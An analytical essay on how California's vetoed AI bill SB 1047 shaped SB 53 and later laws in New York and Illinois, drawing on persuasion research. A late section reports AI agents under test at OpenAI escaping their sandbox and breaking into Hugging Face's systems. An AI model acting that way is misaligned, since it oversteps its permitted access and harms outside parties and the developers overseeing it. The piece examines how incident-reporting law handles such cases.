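In 1975, Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues published the first experiments on making a large request before a smaller one. Their assistants posed as employees of the county's juvenile detention centre, stopped students on campus and asked them to chaperone a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique*, 83 percent of the students who heard only this request refused. Other students were first asked to counsel a young offender for two hours a week for at least two years. After they turned that down, the assistant asked about the zoo trip, and half agreed, three times the rate among students who heard only the zoo request.

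A third group heard about both tasks together and could choose either. A quarter of these students agreed to the zoo trip, so knowing about the larger task helped much less than refusing it. In another experiment, the team tested whether people were simply giving in to someone who asked twice. Some students first heard a different request about as small as the zoo trip, and a third of them then agreed to the trip. The share was the same among students who heard only about the zoo, but it was 54 percent among those who had first refused the two-year commitment.

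This finding has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known findings in social psychology. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated the last of these experiments in Germany. Their assistants approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. After refusing the large request, 51 percent agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 38 percent of people who heard only the small request and 30 percent of those who first heard a similar one. The researchers excluded anyone who accepted the large request, which removed some of the most willing people from that group only and may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

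Researchers have also pooled many such experiments in meta-analyses. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between the technique and compliance at .15 even under the best conditions. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) gives the most recent estimates, which are .14 for whether people agree to a request, across 89 comparisons, and .08 for whether they carry it out, across 53. If half the people in an experiment agree, a correlation of .14 means that about 57 percent agree after refusing a larger request and 43 percent agree without one. A correlation of .08 means 54 and 46 percent. Signing a bill is doing something rather than promising to, so the smaller figure may be the better guide. Either effect could sway an undecided governor, but probably not one who was set against a bill.

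The technique can also fail. UT Austin's *Popular Door in the Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 participants, in which people who tended to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to grant a small request after refusing an extreme one. When the researchers made the small request without the extreme one first, many people in both groups agreed. Erin Burgoon, one of the researchers, concluded that simply asking was less risky.

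### Why refusing one request might make people grant another

Cialdini attributed the effect to reciprocal concession, in which the requester gives way by asking for less and the other person feels obliged to give way in return. This explains why the technique stops working when someone new, who has conceded nothing, makes the second request. Genschow and colleagues read their results as support for this explanation. But *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face* (Tusing and Dillard, 2000) found that people tend to see the exchange as helping rather than bargaining. Researchers also disagree about whether larger concessions work better, as the explanation implies they should.

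Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) compared this explanation with perceptual contrast, in which a request seems smaller because it follows a larger one. In their example from the comic strip *Blondie*, Blondie asks her husband to let her keep a new hat, dress and shoes. When he refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, and he agrees. Her second request is smaller, and she also appears to have made a sacrifice, so either explanation could account for her success. Contrast alone seems too weak to explain the results of Cialdini's experiments. The students who heard about both tasks together could compare them just as easily, yet only a quarter agreed. If people were only comparing the size of the requests, it also shouldn't matter who makes the second one.

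Another explanation is guilt. People who turn down a good cause feel bad, and a smaller favour lets them feel better. This fits the finding that the technique works best for charitable causes, since few people feel guilty about declining to buy something. It also fits the finding that the effect fades quickly. It fits less well with the finding that the same person must make both requests, because a guilty person could presumably feel better by helping someone else.

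Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, tested how much discomfort about refusing a large request affects agreement to a smaller one. A volunteer for a charity asked students at the University of Provence to help every weekend for at least a year, then to help on a single Saturday. Of the students asked only for the Saturday, 29 percent agreed, compared with 52 percent of those who had first refused the year of weekends. When the volunteer added that it was understandable if people couldn't accept the larger request, only 31 percent agreed to the Saturday. When the volunteer said it was hard to understand such refusals, 74 percent agreed. The two requests stayed the same whatever the volunteer said about refusing, so the contrast between them cannot explain these differences. Guilt or a wish not to look callous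 in front of the volunteer can explain them.

### How closely the two bills match the experiments

Terrier and colleagues listed conditions for the effect, drawing on four earlier meta-analyses. The table below compares the main conditions, and some other features of the experiments, with what happened in California.

| In the experiments | In California |
|---|---|
| The person refuses the first request | Newsom and several large companies did, but most legislators did not |
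| The first request is so large that almost everyone refuses | Both houses passed SB 1047 |
| The same person makes both requests | Wiener wrote both bills |
| The second request is plainly smaller | SB 53 dropped the duty of care and liability for harm |
| Both requests serve the same good cause | Both bills address catastrophic risk |
| The second request follows almost immediately | Wiener introduced SB 53 after 100 days, and Newsom signed it after a year |
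| The two people meet face to face | Newsom decided with advice from staff and pressure from lobbyists |
| The requester alone decides what to ask for next | Newsom's working group recommended much of the content |

The delay between the two bills is the biggest problem for the analogy. In 1975 Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes telephoned people and asked them to hand out 15 road safety brochures. When the researchers asked for nothing else, 62 percent agreed. Nearly 90 percent agreed if they had just refused to spend two hours counting cars, but only half did if the second request came seven to ten days after that refusal. Dillard and colleagues likewise found that asking for more first worked only when the delay was brief. If a feeling of guilt or obligation wears off within a week, it is unlikely to have lasted from September 2024 until Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

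The effect of a public refusal may last longer than that of a private one. Reporters, advocates and Wiener could remind Newsom of the veto, whereas nobody reminded Cann's subjects of their refusals. Wiener also behaved like the volunteer who could not understand a refusal. He called the veto a setback that left everyone less safe, which Terrier and colleagues' results suggest would work better than a gracious reply. But this pressure would come from Newsom's concern for his reputation and his promise to return to the subject. He would have faced the same pressure after vetoing a modest bill, so it does not depend on Wiener having asked for too much.

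The students in the experiments had a few seconds to decide and no reason to suspect a technique, whereas a governor has months and advisers who know that legislators ask for more than they expect to get. The Program on Negotiation warns that the technique may become less effective over time if people detect it. Newsom's veto message was largely an argument about general principles of regulation. If he thought about SB 53 in the same way, he may have resembled the abstract thinkers in the Texas experiments, on whom the technique worked badly, though that is only a guess.

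The analogy is weaker still for Newsom, because he was being asked to accept advice he had commissioned from the working group. Unlike the students, who only heard a second request, he therefore had a reason to agree that had nothing to do with returning a favour. The companies did not choose the experts, so this objection applies less to them.

SB 53, the second request, began in January as an even smaller bill, grew in July and shrank again in September. For legislators, the growth from January to July looks more like the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. Dillard and colleagues found that this effect was about as weak as that of asking for more first, with a correlation of .17, but did not depend on the delay between requests. There is little sign of it in the state Senate, where the larger version won fewer votes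 than the small one.

### Did opponents repay Wiener's concessions?

If reciprocal concession applied here, opponents should have softened when Wiener gave something up. He did so several times, which allows a rough test over much shorter delays than the year between Newsom's two decisions.

Wiener amended SB 1047 in 2024 after critics attacked it. He told Frazier and colleagues that he made big changes on open-source models and the shutdown requirement in response to feedback. The amendments did not win over OpenAI, Google, Meta or Newsom. Anthropic moved to qualified support, but it had said beforehand which changes would win it over, so this was an ordinary bargain that can be explained without any feeling of obligation.

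The summer of 2025 offers a closer match. Legislators cut SB 53 within two months to meet opponents' concerns, and the trade associations kept opposing it. The effect would have had to work on lobbyists and their employers. Lobbyists are paid to take each concession and ask for the next, so perhaps nobody should expect them to behave like students who have just refused to help young offenders.

There is better evidence that people judged SB 53 by contrast with SB 1047. Anthropic praised SB 53 by comparison with SB 1047's mandates, and several critics of SB 1047 called SB 53 more balanced. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that opponents had described SB 1047 as far more expansive than it was, and that supporters had read their own hopes into it. If so, SB 53 may have seemed milder compared with what people remembered of SB 1047 than it would have compared with the bill's actual text.

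Yet these critics also had good reasons to prefer a bill without liability for harm. One would need similar critics who considered SB 53 without having seen SB 1047 to separate those reasons from the effect of contrast between the bills. Utah is a poor substitute. Its legislature considered a similar bill without first fighting over a stronger one, and the bill died, but the White House's opposition is enough to explain that. California's legislators are more informative. Most had supported SB 1047, so they had no earlier refusal to make up for, and large majorities still voted for SB 53.

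### The radical flank effect

A related theory, the radical flank effect, concerns movements instead of individual requesters. The effect occurs when an extreme group or demand makes people more or less receptive to a moderate one. It doesn't require an initial refusal or a quick second request, so it might fit a year-long political dispute better.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group whose tactics or aims varied in how radical they were. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates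 seemed less radical by comparison and participants identified with them more.

Radical aims alone did not produce this effect, so it is hard to apply to SB 1047. Wiener's first bill had more demanding aims than his second, but he pursued both by conventional means, through committee hearings and floor votes. The experiments also measured ordinary people's opinions of groups they had just read about, which is quite different from a governor's decision about a statute.

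Another difference is that the radicals and the moderates in the experiments were separate groups, so the moderates could gain from the comparison without being blamed for the radicals. In California the same senator wrote both bills. Anyone who thought SB 1047 reckless had a reason to distrust the next bill from its author, and two of SB 53's three sponsors had also backed SB 1047.

An extreme demand might also help as a threat, if opponents accept a moderate law to avoid a harsher one. After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 talked of allying with unions and other critics of the technology industry to back a much broader bill. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, urged them instead to split it into smaller bills, possibly on audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. Wiener did something close to that, and Ball later praised the result.

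Ball comes closest to fitting the door-in-the-face account, since he rejected the larger bill and welcomed the smaller one. But he had proposed the smaller measures himself more than three months before Wiener introduced SB 53. The prospect of a harsher bill may have made him more eager to compromise. It seems less likely that this prospect still worried the companies in the summer of 2025, when Wiener had already introduced a milder bill and was asking for their views.

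### Was SB 1047 an opening bid?

By his own account, Wiener did not plan to lose with SB 1047 and then win with something smaller, which would have been a deliberate use of the door-in-the-face technique. He did not foresee the scale of the fight, and told Frazier and colleagues that he had expected "a typical tech regulation bill", with some opposition and negotiation, after which he would either pass something or fail.

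A politician would be unlikely to admit to a bluff, so Wiener's conduct in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence than his recollection. He published his outline about six months before SB 1047 and, by his account, texted the link to venture capitalists and senior people in the industry, including some he expected to dislike it. Almost nobody responded. He then sent a draft to several people who later became opponents, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. The bill drew very little discussion for about three months after he introduced it. Someone who made an extreme demand in order to retreat from it would want people to notice it.

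Wiener also kept weakening SB 1047 to get it through, and both houses passed it. Even on the day before the veto, prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied about a one-in-three chance that it would become law. In the experiments, the first request works because practically everyone turns it down, whereas SB 1047 was a serious proposal that came fairly close to succeeding. Wiener called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said it had lost him supporters.

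None of this rules out an unplanned effect. Reciprocity, contrast and guilt all depend on how the recipient perceives the requests, so they can work even if the requester has no strategy. Sincerity might even help, because the recipient has no trick to detect. Wiener's lack of intent therefore counts against a deliberate tactic, but it is little help in judging whether Newsom or the companies found SB 53 easier to accept because SB 1047 had come first.

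### Could the first fight have hardened opponents?

A large demand can also do harm. Stanford's business school has described other experiments by Willer in which extreme protests reduced support even among people who shared the protesters' politics. Conservatives became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement after reading about activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals reacted similarly to anti-Trump protesters who held up traffic to keep his supporters from a campaign event. These results are compatible with the radical flank experiments, because a group can damage its own standing while making a more moderate group look better.

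Opponents of SB 1047 accused Wiener of secrecy and of listening only to people worried about safety. He dismissed much of this as conspiracy theory, but the same suspicion could easily have carried over to his next bill. The main trade associations opposed both bills. If the earlier fight drove any companies to seek a federal ban on state AI laws, they would not show up as opponents in Sacramento.

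Any hardening of opposition was limited in the case of SB 53, though. The bill drew far fewer registered opponents than SB 1047 and fewer votes against it in the Assembly, and the largest developers stopped campaigning in public. If the fight over SB 1047 had left most opponents angrier and better organised, opposition should have grown, unless SB 53's milder content outweighed the anger. Wiener may also have limited the backlash by starting with such a small bill.

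The evidence best supports a modest contrast effect. Critics could compare SB 53 with the harsher SB 1047, and some did so openly. Cialdini's results support contrast less than the other explanations, but nothing in Newsom's public statements suggests that he felt he owed Wiener a signature, and the companies had conceded little when Wiener gave ground before. The comparison probably made SB 53 easier to defend as moderate, but SB 53's lighter duties would have made it easier to accept even for someone who had never heard of SB 1047.

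## Did SB 1047 set a floor that later laws built on?

According to the ratchet account, SB 1047 left behind something that later legislators could build on and opponents could not easily undo. If so, later laws in California, New York and Illinois should keep SB 1047's proposals or add to them, regardless of how Newsom or the companies reacted to a second request. Laws that only repeat SB 53 would be weaker evidence, because SB 53 had already dropped most of what made SB 1047 controversial.

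The idea comes from research on policy feedback, or how laws change the politics that produce later laws. In a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that a policy gives some groups a stake to defend and teaches officials and voters what to expect from government. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell described how Social Security gave older Americans the means and motive to take part in politics, and how they then protected the programme from cuts.

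However, this research is mostly about laws in force. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it never paid a benefit, employed an official or made a company set up a compliance department, so nobody had any of these to defend. John Kingdon's idea of "softening up" fits a failed bill better. In his study of how issues reach the agenda in Washington, he observed that advocates often promote a proposal for years so that it is familiar when a chance to pass it arrives. This effect is weaker than a ratchet because legislators can still easily drop a familiar idea.

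### What survived the veto

Some of SB 1047's disclosure rules survived in SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol, publish any material change within 30 days, and keep the full version until five years after the model went out of use. SB 53 has similar rules for safety frameworks, but it lacks SB 1047's requirement that the protections in the protocol be good enough to meet the developer's legal duty of reasonable care. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The newsletter belongs to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047.

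This overlap only modestly supports the ratchet account. Senator Scott Wiener could reuse his own drafting without anyone requiring him to, and he credited the governor's working group when he added the disclosure duties in July 2025.

The coalition behind SB 1047 also survived. In a statement on the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener predicted that the coalition's work would "continue to bear fruit". Two of the bill's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, did not, but Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel in 2024, later became general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

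The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also kept pursuing audits after SB 1047 failed. In June 2024 the committee proposed that SB 1047 require third-party audits from 2028, which the final bill brought forward to 2026. The committee added audits to SB 53 a year later, and Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026. The persistence of people who wanted audits does not show that opponents found audits hard to remove, and in 2025 opponents got them taken out of SB 53 within two months.

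Newsom's commitment is the hardest to assess. His veto message accepted that California needed safety protocols. If this set a floor, he would have found it hard to reverse that position, but he never tried to, so nobody knows how hard it would have been.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Alex Bores, a member of the state Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, wrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on the condition that legislators amend it soon.

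| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Same definition as SB 53 | Mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophe |
| Deadline for most reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
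| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No | No |

New York's original act, passed nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, appears to reuse much of that bill. The San Francisco Public Press, comparing the act with SB 53 in September 2025, quoted New York's test for an incident as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". SB 1047 had defined an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Both definitions also list models that act without a user's request, and the theft or escape of a model. The act's fines match what SB 1047's percentages of computing cost would have come to for a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

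The amendment Hochul required replaced most of that with text from SB 53. Bores and Gounardes introduced it on 8 January 2026. It was more than twice as long as the act it rewrote, and the San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions taken from California matched SB 53's text by about 95 percent. Gounardes told the newspaper that Hochul's office had insisted on using California's text and that he could not change its mind. Newsom said on the same day that New York had "adopted our approach". The 72-hour deadline was one of the few stricter provisions that survived.

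SB 53 therefore worked as a ceiling in New York. The state's legislature had gone further than California, but Governor Hochul brought the law back to California's level. This fits poorly with the ratchet account, which assumes that retreat is difficult. Hochul removed the bill's strongest provisions even though 73 of 79 letters to New York legislators about it were supportive and polls put public support at 84 percent.

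Hochul also faced heavy lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors and executives had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against the act. Without SB 53 to copy, she might have vetoed the act or demanded different cuts, so California's law may have saved it as well as weakened it. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, she would have had a stricter California law to copy, so his veto may have led to a weaker law in New York.

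### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois used SB 53 as a floor. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, has the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53 but also requires audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under SB 315, large frontier developers must have qualified outsiders audit how they handle catastrophic risk every year, starting in 2028. SB 1047's audits would have started in 2026, and the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would have started in 2030.

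It is less clear that Illinois got the idea of outside audits from SB 1047. Legislators there could have taken it from either California bill, but by 2026 outside checks on AI also had support in states that had never debated anything like SB 1047. Kalkar and colleagues list a Virginia law that directs a state commission to study the idea, a Connecticut pilot with up to five approved organisations, and an Ohio bill to create voluntary licences for such organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, licensed outsiders would assess the largest developers every six months. People who followed AI policy knew about audits from SB 1047, but also from finance and other industries that have used auditors for generations.

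The legislators behind these laws cooperate. In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and an Illinois state representative, Daniel Didech, jointly asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Their cooperation makes it more likely that ideas pass between the states, but it doesn't show where Illinois got this one.

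California partly returned to audits in September 2026 with two laws. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, has the state's Government Operations Agency approve independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that show they have the expertise, independence and methods to evaluate AI. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives the agency's deadline as 1 January 2028. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 and sets standards for their independence. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan said that the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", but neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor or verification organisation.

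SB 1047 would have required developers to hire auditors, and the same Government Operations Agency would have written the audit rules. The 2026 laws provide for state-approved auditors but don't require anyone to use them, so they go beyond SB 53 but stop short of SB 1047. They may still make a later mandate easier. SB 53's proposed audits were delayed until 2030 because there were too few auditors. Once the state has approved some, that objection will be weaker, and the auditors will have a commercial reason to want a mandate. Pierson described this kind of feedback, but here it would start with a law that passed in 2026, not with a bill that failed in 2024.

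### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, and one of its main purposes was to ensure that the state learned of dangerous events at frontier developers. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he also acknowledged that the public knew of this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

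*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains the gap. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and after late cuts to the bill, three of them require actual harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

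Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's agents might meet the first two conditions but doubted the third, because the incident caused little financial loss and nothing close to mass casualties. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Snow's reading of the law is therefore reasonable, but a court could disagree.

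A spokesperson for Snow's office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary breaches, but it is a poor reason to leave out one of the first known cases of AI agents attacking another company without a human directing them. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular. A state collects reports to find out whether an event reveals a new danger, but SB 53 requires a developer to report an event that caused no harm only if it already reveals such a danger. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than a date and a short summary.

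At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn, and that it was unclear whether any company was complying. When she asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not give a number. He said the office was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

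Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. If he finds that OpenAI broke the promises in its safety framework, he can seek a penalty under SB 53, even though the company had no duty to report the incident.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener believes so. In July 2026 he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because of its "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but his claim can be checked against the text of SB 1047.

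SB 1047's reporting rule was much broader. A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General about any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill listed four kinds of incident, and two of them fit the OpenAI case well. One was a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user"; OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to hack an outside company. The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The rule did not require injury or deception, and it had no exception for evaluations.

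But SB 1047 did have one condition much like the one that troubled Arnold and Llerena in SB 53. The incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model with little human oversight. OpenAI could have argued that the incident revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. That argument seems weak after agents have left a test environment and entered another company's systems, but the bill did not rule it out. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the incident, though he is more confident than the bill's text allows.

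The state might not have learned of the intrusion much sooner from the report. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and OpenAI then disclosed it publicly. The 72-hour reporting period would have started only when OpenAI knew enough to believe that an incident had occurred. SB 1047 could have made more difference earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity met the bill's definition of an incident, the Attorney General would have heard of the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

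Wiener's claim is weaker if "covered" means that SB 1047 would have made OpenAI's conduct illegal. The bill's ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The Attorney General would have had to show that the evaluation was unreasonable, or that OpenAI had broken another duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. He could then have sought one of the bill's larger fines, because those applied to theft and property damage as well as injury.

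Audits might also have helped. SB 1047's auditors would have had access to unredacted documents and assessed a developer's internal controls, and the Attorney General could have demanded their full report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's terms. They examined a period of 18 days and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also gave METR about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the work, according to The Next Web. But a yearly compliance audit is different from an investigation of a particular failure, and OpenAI's first audit might not have been finished by July 2026.

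### What the veto cost

A former OpenAI employee, whom Mission Local did not name, estimated that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That matches the gap for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026 and Illinois will require from 2028. For disclosure the delay was one year, from January 2025 to January 2026. SB 1047's fines for harm would not have applied until January 2026, so California would not have had them in 2025 even without the veto. SB 1047 would also have created a duty of care, but SB 53 has none, so there is no later date to compare.

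Bores and Calvin made the same case to Mission Local. Bores called the veto a mistake and argued that governments should plan for AI attacks as they do for other national security threats. Calvin thought that under SB 1047 the state could already have been working on mandatory audits, and that companies would have had to do more to prevent a loss of control. Both men had campaigned for stricter laws, so their views are not surprising, but the incident was close to what SB 1047's supporters had warned about in 2024.

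Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the criticism, saying that he had signed SB 53 to address frontier AI and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But in its yearly review, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would then have to pass.

Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047 in 2024. Khanna said that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level", through an AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. A federal regulator could well do the job better than California, but Congress had not created one by the time of the incident, so his answer is not a reason for California to have gone without its own rules in the meantime.

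OpenAI made the most striking change of position when, in August 2026, it called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Both are duties to take precautions, of the kind SB 1047 relied on and SB 53 mostly avoids. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. He accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway.

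Newsom moved in the same direction a few weeks later, on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked how the state could require a "kill switch", outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of safety frameworks, and reports of a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. SB 1047 had contained some version of each. In February, seven months before Newsom's order, Wiener had predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

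This fits Kingdon's idea of "softening up" better than a ratchet. SB 1047 had put these measures into legal language and made them familiar, so they were ready when Newsom wanted them. But SB 1047 did not force him to return to them. He had left them out of California law for two years with little apparent political damage, and came back to them after AI agents attacked other companies and the public became alarmed.

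If California adopts them, the veto will have delayed them by at least two years. The known harm from that delay is modest so far, since nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the state learned of the incident anyway. The delay would look much worse if a similar incident had shut down a hospital, or if a company had not disclosed an incident.

SB 1047 also might not have lasted until 2026. Companies might have challenged it in court, as xAI later challenged Colorado's AI Act, and Republicans in Congress could have used it in the spring of 2025 as their main example of why states should not regulate AI. SB 53 was easier for companies to tolerate and for other states to copy, which is the best argument that California was better off with it. But New York and Illinois also copied its definition of a critical safety incident, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported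 in any of the three states.

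## Would SB 53 have passed without SB 1047?

Wiener drew on SB 1047's text and its supporters when he wrote SB 53, but California might have passed a similar law without either. AI systems improved quickly after the veto, New York was working on its own law, many people were uneasy about AI, Newsom wanted to be president, and Wiener had been interested in frontier safety since 2023. Any of these could have helped produce a law, but SB 1047 had already influenced some of them, so they are not all rival explanations.

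### Causes that could have worked without SB 1047

Newsom asked for evidence about frontier models when he vetoed SB 1047, and over the next eight months the companies that build them supplied much of it. Bommasani and colleagues collected the companies' findings in the working group's report, in a section on what had changed since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk level "medium" for cyberattacks, for models acting without human oversight, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. In May Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Google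 reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

The companies would have trained and tested these models even if Wiener had not written SB 1047, so this cause is independent of the bill. But the bill affected how the findings reached Newsom, because its veto led him to convene the working group that put them into an official report. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted the report's warning about "concerning capability jumps" while SB 53 awaited Newsom's signature. The findings came too late to explain why Wiener tried again, since he introduced SB 53 in January. They probably made it easier for Newsom to say that he now had his evidence, but it is unclear whether they changed his mind, because he had already accepted in 2024 that the state needed safety protocols.

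There is less evidence that competition with New York helped SB 53 pass. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, less than a month before Wiener expanded SB 53. This gave legislators who wanted California to lead a reason to hurry, and companies a reason to prefer a mild Californian law to a strict one from New York. But Wiener had been waiting for the working group's final report, which also came out in June. When his office argued in September that the governor should sign SB 53, it compared the bill with the European Union's AI Act and did not mention New York. The RAISE Act also appears to have borrowed from SB 1047, so any pressure it put on California would have been partly due to SB 1047.

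Public concern about AI predated both of Wiener's bills. In a 2023 survey that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 percent of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. Transformer noted in September 2025 that most people worried more about losing their jobs and about chatbots that help teenagers take their own lives than about catastrophic risk. Dean Ball told the publication that he doubted the average American would trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk". Public concern may have made Newsom keener to sign some AI law in 2025, but it doesn't explain well why he signed SB 53.

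Newsom's political ambitions gave him reasons both to sign SB 53 and to veto it. According to Transformer, signing could raise his national profile as someone willing to take on large technology companies, and his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, publicly supported AI regulation. But he also needed the industry's money, and allies such as the venture capitalist Ron Conway might have persuaded him that SB 53 was too much like SB 1047. He had much the same incentives when he vetoed that bill in 2024, so they explain his different decision in 2025 only if the balance between them had shifted. The veto of SB 1047 may itself have shifted it, because critics accused him of giving in to the industry and he could answer them by signing a milder bill.

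Wiener's persistence is the hardest cause to classify. He had outlined a frontier AI law before he wrote SB 1047, and after the veto he introduced his next bill before the working group reported. "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill," he told KQED in January 2025. His interest in the subject produced both bills, so SB 53's success did not necessarily depend on SB 1047 or its defeat.

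SB 1047 did give him support to build on. He told KQED that after the veto he immediately began talking to the bill's supporters and critics about a way forward, and that he still had the support of Anthropic, which had helped to redraft SB 1047. He also said that the Legislature, which had passed SB 1047, was "on record" as willing to deal with catastrophic AI risks.

### Bills that came back after a veto

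If Newsom often vetoes a bill and then signs a revised version, his signing of SB 53 needs no special explanation, such as guilt over vetoing SB 1047 or a commitment he could not escape. Since 2024, he has signed revised versions of at least three other technology bills he had vetoed. But he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks twice.

| Vetoed bill | Newsom's main objection | What changed | Result |
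|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024), frontier AI | Stringent standards, a crude threshold and too little evidence | Disclosure replaced the duty of care, but the computing threshold stayed | Signed SB 53 in 2025 |
| AB 3048 (2024), privacy settings | A mandate on mobile operating systems | The new bill covered only browsers | Signed AB 566 in 2025 |
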